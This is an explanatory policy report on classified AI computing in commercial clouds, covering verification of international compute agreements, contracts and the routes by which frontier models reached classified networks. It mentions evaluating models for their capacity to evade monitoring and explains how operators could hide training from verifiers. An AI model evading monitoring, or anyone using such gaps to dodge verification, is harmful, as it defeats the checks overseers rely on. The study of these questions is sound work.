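# Classified government AI on commercial clouds: how military computing could be separated from monitored civilian computing

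## What classified AI computing is and why a monitoring agreement has to deal with it

Classified AI computing is the training or running of AI models on computers that a government has approved for secret data. In the United States, private companies supply part of it. Four hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing worldwide), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, also run separate clouds for American military and intelligence agencies. Since 2024, the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have been putting copies of those models on classified networks.

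Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would monitor large-scale AI computing, much as they monitor nuclear material. A state that signed one would probably want a military exemption, a clause that frees its military and intelligence computing from some or all of the monitoring. This exemption would be hard to write because military and civilian users rely on the same chip suppliers and on engineers employed by the same firm. For example, one company may train a model in a commercial data centre, sell access to the public, and run an identical copy for an intelligence agency on a network that no foreign inspector may see.

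### Secrecy levels and the clouds built for them

American officials classify information by the harm its release could do. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential for information whose release could damage national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see classified material, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a work reason. The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. An inspector from an international body would start with no clearance and would not be on any of these lists.

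The US Defense Department translates these levels into requirements for cloud companies through a scale of Impact Levels (IL). IL2 covers public and other low-risk data. IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, with tighter rules at IL5. IL6 covers data up to Secret, and the department uses IL7 as a label for work above that. The step from IL5 to IL6 matters most for a monitoring agreement, because from IL6 up it can be a crime to show a log file to someone not authorized to see it, while the obstacles an outside inspector faces at lower levels, such as trade secrets, privacy and export law, are negotiable.

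Cloud providers organise their data centres into regions, each a group of data centres run as one unit. A classified region is one that the government has approved for Secret or Top Secret data. These regions are typically air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to any less protected network. The provider's own security-cleared employees may still operate them.

The air gap limits what the cloud provider and the model developer know. In a commercial region, records of who used which chips go to the provider's billing and engineering teams, and a model developer can watch for misuse of its public service. In an air-gapped region, such records stay inside unless someone with authority releases them. An authorised person can still bring a model in, because a model is a file. A developer may therefore know very little about how an agency uses its copy of a model, even if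 the developer knows a great deal about how the public uses the same model.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

The file holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it, and post-training then makes the raw model useful. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model using a smaller body of data, such as an agency's own intelligence reports. Running the model, called inference, does not change the weights.

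A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, while a modest fine-tuning job may need only a few chips for a few days. Answering a single query takes very little computing, though a popular service can use more chips than training its model did. A rule aimed at training would therefore seem to cover the large runs without affecting an agency's everyday use.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference, so from outside the building the work can look like ordinary service to users. It can also make a model considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had nearly the same pre-training loss (a measure of how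 badly the raw model predicts text), but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The index runs used different set-ups, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. Still, an agency that receives a finished model could use reinforcement learning to make it more capable without repeating pre-training, the most conspicuous stage.

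The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

$$C = N \times P \times U \times t$$

Here $C$ is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is each chip's peak operations per second, $U$ is the utilisation (the fraction of that peak the run achieves), and $t$ is the time in seconds. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent is taken here as $10^{15}$ operations per second and about 1 kilowatt of data centre power.

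As a worked example, take 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The site would draw about 10 megawatts. Someone checking the claim could look up $P$ and estimate $N$ from deliveries or the power supply. Utilisation is harder to determine: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had estimates of it for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training runs. An operator who reports 20% utilisation when the true figure is 40% has hidden half the operations, and in a classified region the records that would reveal this are secret.

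### What a verifier would check

A compute-monitoring agreement needs a verifier, whether another state or an international body, to check that the parties comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025), describes the verifier's job in more detail than most accounts. It proposes a framework adapted from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The framework covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Owners and users of that much computing would have to declare what they own and what they do with it, and the verifier would test those declarations.

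For declared uses, the verifier first confirms that the declaration is true, meaning that the company trained the declared model with the declared code and data. Because a true declaration can still describe a violation, the verifier then checks that the declared activity is allowed, for instance by testing the model for dangerous abilities.

An operator can hide undeclared uses in two places. It might run secret work on chips the verifier already knows about, so the verifier has to account for how those chips' time is used. Or it might own chips that nobody has declared, so the verifier also has to look for hidden data centres, and for hidden clusters inside known ones. If all four checks succeed, no large-scale violation took place, except possibly one made up of small violations across categories. Baker and colleagues suggest building a safety margin into the thresholds to cover that case.

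They also observe that a cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. This is why a military exemption is so awkward. If a state declares its classified data centres and the number of chips in each, but keeps secret what the chips are used for, the verifier can still search for hidden sites. But it cannot account for the chips' time inside the declared ones, so an operator could hide prohibited work there. If the state keeps the sites secret as well, the search for hidden data centres also suffers, because any unexplained building might be a lawful military one.

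The arrangement with declared sites is the easier of the two to defend, and it has a partial precedent. Baker and colleagues regard information about who owns chips as less sensitive than information about their use, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But declarations of use in their scheme would include weights, training code and the data the model processes once deployed, which for an intelligence agency means the questions its analysts ask.

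The proposed solution is technology that lets a verifier run a test without seeing the secrets. The data goes into a machine that both sides trust, and little more than a pass or fail comes out. Some versions depend on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. Baker and colleagues expect that these technical methods could still be evaded until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but they are poorly suited to a classified region, where an employee who talks to a foreign inspector risks prison.

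An agreement need not exempt the military. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes, which might be imposed by restricting training on weapons data. They add that models too small for their methods to check may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a stricter principle: wherever enough computing exists to break an agreement, it must be under control. The paper compares eight sets of proposals and finds more attention to chips already under monitoring than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. It covers technical feasibility but leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, including military exemptions. A military exemption puts computing outside the control regime with every party's consent, and satellites and chip registries cannot fix that.

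### The rules in force in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. Monitoring of commercial AI computing exists only in pieces, each made for a different purpose.

The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a rule about the size of training runs. It requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would be over that line by the end of 2028. Developers initially estimate the training compute of their own models, and there is no standing inspection of the data centres they use. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

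In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export control rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop foreign customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out who their customers are, but it does little to establish what those customers train, and it does not cover an American agency using an American cloud.

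Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30, 2026. His government hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. The announcement contains no compute threshold and no provision for military use. Britain wants international agreement before it writes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact comes to include enforceable independent checks, its drafters will have to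 decide whether those checks apply to classified cloud regions.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Most proposals for monitoring depend on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules apply. Choosing that threshold became harder in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He attributed this to fast progress in algorithms.

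American officials used the $10^{26}$ figure to define "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export scheme that the next administration abandoned. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's 2026 models, both civilian and classified. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, though Kaplan's statement gives only an upper bound on their training compute.

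The formula turns these totals into hardware. The table assumes a 90-day run at 40% utilisation.

| Training operations | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ (the EU line) | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| $10^{26}$ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 96,000 | 96 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the required computing shrinks. A classified region has less need to be hidden, because its location can be known as long as nobody may ask what it is used for. The number of chips it holds then becomes the main concern. About 8,000 H100-equivalents could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a full year. A cap on chips in exempt facilities would have to be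 low to rule that out, perhaps lower than the number an agency needs just to run the models it has bought.

How bad this is for monitoring is in dispute. The pseudonymous opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The writer was thinking of Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them is monitored. If smaller clusters suffice, publication helps the unmonitored ones. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities take. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Nesov guesses that the larger Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third,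 so matching it would still take $10^{26}$.

These are guesses. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had just halved an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 series, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Outsiders would have far less information about a model trained in a classified region than about a commercial product like Claude.

The compute threshold was already becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability before Kaplan's disclosure. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more of it usually meant a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from data that other models generate, and regulators often don't count that computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using a threshold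 only as a first filter to identify models that need closer review, and revising it as the technology changes. That advice is still sound. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lower the threshold and revise it often, and it weakens the case for any plan in which counting operations is the only check.

Kaplan would rather judge models by their final abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and their part in building new AI, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. This is hard to do for classified computing, because a verifier can estimate a building's chips and megawatts from outside but needs access to a model to test it, and the exemption for a classified facility exists to prevent that access. Measures of computing are becoming less accurate, while the better measures need access that no intelligence agency has offered. Can a state keep foreign inspectors out of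 its classified computing, on clouds run by the same companies that serve everyone else, and still give other states good reason to believe that no forbidden training is happening there?

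## Listing the classified cloud regions and the contracts that pay for them

A verifier needs to know how much classified computing there is before judging what might be happening inside it. An ideal inventory would list the operator, location, approval level and number of AI chips for every classified region. The companies' public sales pages list the operators and most of the approvals, because agencies have to know what they may buy. Nearly all the locations and chip counts are missing, and the contracts help fill these gaps less than their size suggests.

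Military and intelligence agencies approve cloud services separately. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, issues the IL6 authorisation that cloud services need for military users. Intelligence agencies approve computer systems under Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, while ICD 705 sets standards for the buildings that house them. Each service within a cloud region also needs its own approval. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud in 2021, but its service offering OpenAI's models there did not get approval until January 2025. An inventory therefore needs a date for each AI service as well as each region.

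### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold classified cloud computing longer than any other commercial provider. In 2013 the CIA gave it a ten-year, $600 million contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). In 2014 AWS opened Top Secret-East, which Amazon describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud approved for classified work. It opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level, Top Secret-West and Secret-West. AWS announced the launch of Secret-West at its 2025 customer conference.

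A single region can include many buildings. ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region* reports that Top Secret-West has several availability zones, which are clusters of data centres that can back each other up if one fails. These sites are separate from the agencies' own premises. Customers of the Secret region, for example, can connect to it from their own networks over a dedicated line.

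The Secret region has both IL6 and ICD 503 approval, and AWS publishes a list of the services that the IL6 approval covers. For AI work, Amazon offers government customers SageMaker for training and customising models, and Bedrock for running them. The models include Amazon's own Nova, Anthropic's Claude and several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon promises wider access to these services and models across its government regions, but its announcement does not list which models already run at which level.

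AWS also sells classified computing, including generative AI, to cleared organisations outside government through its Secret Cloud for Industry. A weapons maker could presumably use it to have its own staff train a model on Secret data. An inventory that recorded only government users would omit such work.

Amazon's two GovCloud regions, the older of which dates from 2011, hold sensitive but unclassified government data. They matter here mainly because Amazon's largest construction plan gives a single power figure for GovCloud and the classified regions combined.

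### Microsoft

According to Microsoft, its Azure cloud has three government versions. Azure Government is unclassified and is approved up to IL5. Azure Government Secret has IL6 and ICD 503 approval and connects directly to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret data. Azure Government Top Secret has ICD 503 approval and runs in buildings that meet ICD 705.

The Secret version has three dedicated regions more than 500 miles apart, and security-cleared US citizens operate them, according to Microsoft's announcement of its IL6 approval. The Top Secret version became generally available in August 2021 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2021). Microsoft said it had "multiple geographically separate regions" and more than 60 services, but did not say how many regions there were or, according to Data Center Dynamics, where they were.

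Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) includes Azure OpenAI, the service that offers OpenAI's models, among 26 products that gained Top Secret approval. DISA approved the service at IL6 a few weeks later, so it was then authorized at every U.S. government classification level, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). A year later, customers of the Secret and Top Secret clouds could use a much newer model, GPT-5.2, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) has since brought GPT-5.6 to Azure Government, the unclassified cloud, in a September announcement that did not cover the Secret or Top Secret clouds.

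Prompts, outputs and training data stay inside the Top Secret service, and OpenAI has no access to them, so it could not report on an agency's use even if a treaty required it to. Training models behind the classification boundary is an ordinary, advertised use of the service. Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data, and a second approved product, Azure Machine Learning, lets them bring or build their own large language models.

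Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025), a December post with nearly the same title as the January one, announced Nvidia H200 chips in both classified clouds. Each virtual machine has eight of them, and customers can link machines into deployments of thousands of chips over the kind of fast network that large training runs need. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100 and has more memory. About 3,200 H200s could reach the EU's compute threshold in a 90-day run, so a deployment of the advertised size could be large enough. Microsoft said it was "actively expanding" its capacity in the two clouds but gave no totals, and nothing public shows whether any agency has used thousands of chips at once.

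Microsoft also sells Azure Local, which runs Azure services, including AI, on the customer's own hardware at sites that may be air-gapped. An agency could run it in a building that Microsoft does not operate, and a count of Azure regions would not include that system.

### Google and Oracle

Google's main classified product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, has from the start been a cloud that the agency using it hosts and controls. Palmer, in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, announced its approval for intelligence agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels and for the Defense Department at Top Secret. It also had IL6 approval, which covers the Defense Department's Secret data, by April 2026, when Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* was last reviewed.

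That document is one of the more useful public sources for an inventory, because it lists item by item what the IL6 approval covers. The list includes servers with AI chips, a workbench for developing models, and two sizes of Google's frontier model, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, but doesn't give their version numbers. It also includes audit logging, capacity management and billing reports. The agency's copy of the system can therefore keep many of the records a verifier would want, on premises the agency controls.

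Each sale could create a new classified AI site in an existing building. The information to request from Google is therefore the number of installations and the chips it shipped to each, neither of which is public.

Oracle keeps its classified business apart from its other defence work. Its US Defense Cloud is approved for IL2, IL4 and IL5, while Secret and Top Secret work goes to its National Security Regions, which are air-gapped and meet IL6 and ICD 503. Oracle's description of these regions gives no approval dates. The company lists generative AI among its cloud products and says that nearly all its services will reach government regions after certification, but it does not make clear which are running there now. Like its rivals, Oracle also sells equipment for customers' own sites, including portable units for places with poor connections.

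### How the Pentagon buys from all four

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is the Pentagon's December 2022 contract for buying cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Officials wanted a single contract that covered Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret computing and let them buy directly from the companies rather than through a reseller (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

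Each of the four companies has its own contract, under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The department may order up to that amount but is committed to buying very little. It buys through task orders. A military organisation brings its needs to DISA, compares what the companies offer, and places an order, usually at a fixed price. The contract text that the Department of Defense (2024) released also lets organisations across the department place orders themselves. DISA now takes an average of 45 business days to award an order, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026).

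JWCC orders started slowly and then grew quickly. In August 2023, DISA's director told Defense News (2023) and others that there had been 13, worth just over $200 million. AFCEA reported the next increase in *The Military's Cloud Sees Almost $1 Billion in Task Orders*. The total had reached $2.7 billion by a 2025 conference that MeriTalk (2025) covered, and DISA officials later told Perez, also of MeriTalk, that it had passed $3.9 billion. In 2026, JWCC's programme manager said there had been more than 200 orders. AFCEA quotes her as saying their lifetime value was "just over $7 million", which must be a slip, perhaps for billion.

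The department has committed much less money. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cites procurement data showing about $1 billion obligated by September 2026. Amazon had 55% of that, Microsoft had 28%, and Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17%. The figures are compatible because an order's value covers everything the customer may buy over several years, while an obligation is money the government has legally set aside so far.

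A verifier would mainly want to know the classified share, and only one public breakdown exists. George Lamb, a cloud official in the Pentagon's technology office, said in 2025 that about 50% of the $2.7 billion was for unclassified work, about 30% for classified, and "the remaining 10 percent" for top secret. These figures add up to only 90%. If the missing tenth was a rounding problem or a misstatement, the classified total could be anywhere from $1.08 billion to $1.35 billion. A year later the programme manager said that most of JWCC's workload was at IL5 and IL6, but IL5 is for unclassified work and IL6 is for Secret work, so this doesn't reveal the classified share.

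Task orders also don't correspond to individual projects. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy set up one order for each of the four providers and began routing its purchases through these orders. The Navy expects bulk discounts and a clearer view of its spending. But a training cluster would now fall under the same order as the Navy's ordinary file storage, so outsiders couldn't tell them apart.

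Much military cloud spending also bypasses JWCC. The Pentagon initially required JWCC only for top-secret work, and Lamb said of the rest, "I know there's a lot more out there." The Air Force has its own programme, Cloud One, and ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* reports that Amazon received a $581 million contract for it. DISA runs ten data centres and a private cloud called Stratus, some of it overseas. If the Pentagon's own cloud officials cannot see all of the department's cloud use, a foreign verifier working from published contracts is unlikely to.

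### The contract that replaces JWCC

JWCC's last option year starts on November 28, 2026 and runs into November 2027 (Department of Defense, 2024).

Its successor, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, has two parts. The Core contract is for hyperscalers. DISA put it out to bid in September 2026 with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over five years and an option for five more, and offers were due on October 6. By early December there were no reports of an award. DISA planned to begin awarding contracts in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). The second contract, Premier, will cover smaller cloud providers, software companies and start-ups. DISA expects to open bidding for it in early 2027 and make awards by that autumn.

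The list of four companies could change. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, describes a competition open to any American hyperscale provider, and AFCEA's account mentions IBM as a candidate. With Premier added, many more companies may soon provide classified AI services. Core will also be open to customers across the federal government, so its totals will reflect military use even less accurately than JWCC's do.

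The draft requirements that DefenseScoop read would make an inventory harder to keep current. They call for AI services at every classification level, for both training and running models. They also cover equipment that soldiers can carry or mount on vehicles, and modular data centres that the military can move, all of which a list of fixed regions would miss. The portable units are far too small for frontier training, but a modular data centre might not be, and a verifier would want each one registered by its chips rather than its address.

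The Pentagon also wants the companies to provide secure ways to move data between classification levels, so the new contract would make it more routine for files to cross the air gap. This is useful for intelligence analysts, but it would also make it easier to start a training run in a commercial region and finish it in a classified one.

### The intelligence agencies' contract

The CIA buys cloud services for the whole intelligence community through a contract called Commercial Cloud Enterprise, or C2E. It followed a 2013 deal under which Amazon was the sole supplier. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle as the winners, which compete for task orders from 17 agencies over 15 years. The contract is worth "tens of billions" of dollars according to procurement papers, but the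 CIA has never disclosed a ceiling.

The list of C2E winners came from press reports. The CIA would not confirm how many companies had won or which they were, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*. Microsoft and Google confirmed their own awards, but Amazon declined to confirm its own. Microsoft still lists C2E among the ways to buy Azure, so the contract remains in use, but it has no public running total of orders like JWCC's.

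Intelligence agencies also buy cloud services outside C2E. TechHQ reports that in 2021 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, chose Amazon for a $10 billion cloud contract code-named WildandStormy, and that Microsoft protested the award. That contract is worth more than JWCC's entire ceiling. Most classified AI computing may well take place on the intelligence side, about which the least is published.

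### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon's construction plan is the best public indication of how much new computing capacity the US government will get. The company intends to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. It plans to install both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's. In its announcement, Amazon said construction would start in 2026 but did not give a completion date, list the sites or say how the 1.3 gigawatts would be divided among the three kinds of region.

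Amazon alone may invest $50 billion, while JWCC and the Core contract together have a ceiling of $30.6 billion for all vendors and all kinds of cloud service over about 15 years. Amazon must be expecting much of its return from civilian agencies, the intelligence community, or unannounced contracts, so an estimate of its government capacity based on the Pentagon's published orders would be far too low.

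### What the public figures can and cannot establish

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Names of Amazon's classified regions; number and spacing of Microsoft's Secret regions | Addresses; number of Microsoft's Top Secret regions; number of Google installations at agencies |
| Approvals | Secret and Top Secret for all four providers | Which units or contractors use each service |
| AI services | OpenAI models on Azure at both levels; Gemini Pro and Flash at IL6 | What customers train, fine-tune or ask |
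| Chips | Presence of H200s in both of Microsoft's classified clouds | Chip counts at any provider |
| Power | Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts | The secret and unclassified shares; capacity already in place |
| Pentagon spending | JWCC's ceiling, total orders, obligations by company | Spending on AI chips; a full split by classification level |
| Intelligence spending | "Tens of billions" over 15 years for C2E | The ceiling, the orders and their contents |

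A verifier can use power capacity to estimate an upper bound on computing in the classified regions. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which could perform roughly $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The lower bound is close to zero, because Amazon could put almost all of the capacity into GovCloud, which is unclassified. This range is too wide to be useful, because a run of $10^{26}$ operations over 90 days needs only 32 megawatts, or 2.5% of the total. Even if Amazon built 97% of the new capacity for unclassified work, the remainder would be enough for such a run.

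The upper bound is also approximate. Newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt than an H100, so the same power could support more training than this calculation suggests. But part of the capacity will go to scientific simulation. The 1.3 gigawatts will add to whatever capacity Amazon's classified regions already have.

Spending can be turned into chips in a similar way, with one more assumption. Suppose an agency rents an H100-equivalent for $3 an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration. JWCC promises commercial prices or better, and Oracle says its prices are about the same at every classification level, so a commercial rate is a reasonable guide. If the whole classified share of the $2.7 billion in orders, at its highest estimate, went on AI chips, it would buy:

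$$\frac{1.35 \times 10^{9}\ \text{dollars}}{3\ \text{dollars per hour} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 51{,}000\ \text{chip-years}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 8,000 chip-years, so the money would cover six such runs. It could also have paid for none, since the same orders buy storage, databases and technical support. The estimate leaves out C2E, the Air Force's programme, and any chips that a provider has installed but not yet rented out. Those idle chips are the ones an agency could start using at short notice, without a new building or contract.

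## Tracing how frontier models reached classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get a model into the Pentagon's classified work, and it did so through other companies. In 2024, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, began offering Anthropic's Claude, hosted on Amazon's cloud, in its products. By 2026, the Pentagon had banned Claude, signed agreements with eight other suppliers and moved most of its classified AI work to their models. Under these arrangements, different parties held the weights, the servers and the usage records, and a verifier would need to know who held each.

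### Claude's route through Palantir and Amazon

The best public account of how Claude was deployed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). Most of its technical facts are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users, through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

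One of those platforms was Palantir's Maven, which military staff use for intelligence and targeting. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven by the time of the ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The platform companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so soldiers received the rules on what they could do with Claude through a contractor.

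After an 18-month review, the department's counterintelligence agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude gained approval for unclassified cloud work up to IL5.

### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, worth up to $200 million each and $800 million in total.

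The announcement described the work only as developing "agentic AI workflows", meaning AI that carries out tasks in several steps. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit provided more detail, producing over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the department.

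Under these contracts the military could give the developers test datasets for defence tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers would comment on Pentagon strategy, report on how their models performed and predict where the technology was going. They would also send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified settings.

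One stated aim was the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is much more limited than training a model on classified data, which the Pentagon has also planned to do. But a developer that receives a military test dataset can use it to improve its next model in an ordinary commercial data centre. The resulting model could reflect military needs even though no training took place in a classified region, and a boundary drawn around buildings would not cover that work.

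The contracts also required "risk forecasting," in which developers predict the dangers that upcoming models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the forecasts so far had little evidence behind them. Her objection would apply equally to an international agreement that relied on developers' own forecasts. A verifier could still use the forecasts as a record of what a government expected its suppliers to build next.

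### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work up to IL5. Google's Gemini was the first model available. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the site, sending "tens of millions" of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Pentagon figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

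Other models took longer to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both went live on August 31. By late September the site had about half a million "power users", according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

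The May figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing this kind of service needs. Suppose that staff sent 50 million prompts in five months, that each prompt and its answer came to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and that the model used 100 billion weights for each token at two operations per weight. These are illustrative assumptions:

$$5 \times 10^{7} \times 2{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

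At 10% utilisation, about 15 H100-equivalents could do that work in five months. Agents use far more computing than chats, and demand has peaks, but even a hundred times as much computing would take only about 1,500 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what a 90-day training run needs to reach the EU's threshold. Giving staff a chatbot would therefore not justify a military's request for tens of thousands of exempt chips.

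### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

GenAI.mil was also where the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began. In autumn 2025, while the two were discussing whether to add Claude to the site, the department told Anthropic it must first drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

By January 2026 Anthropic had already loosened its terms for defence work to permit foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

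Pentagon officials held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a similar argument after the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he wrote that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

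Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

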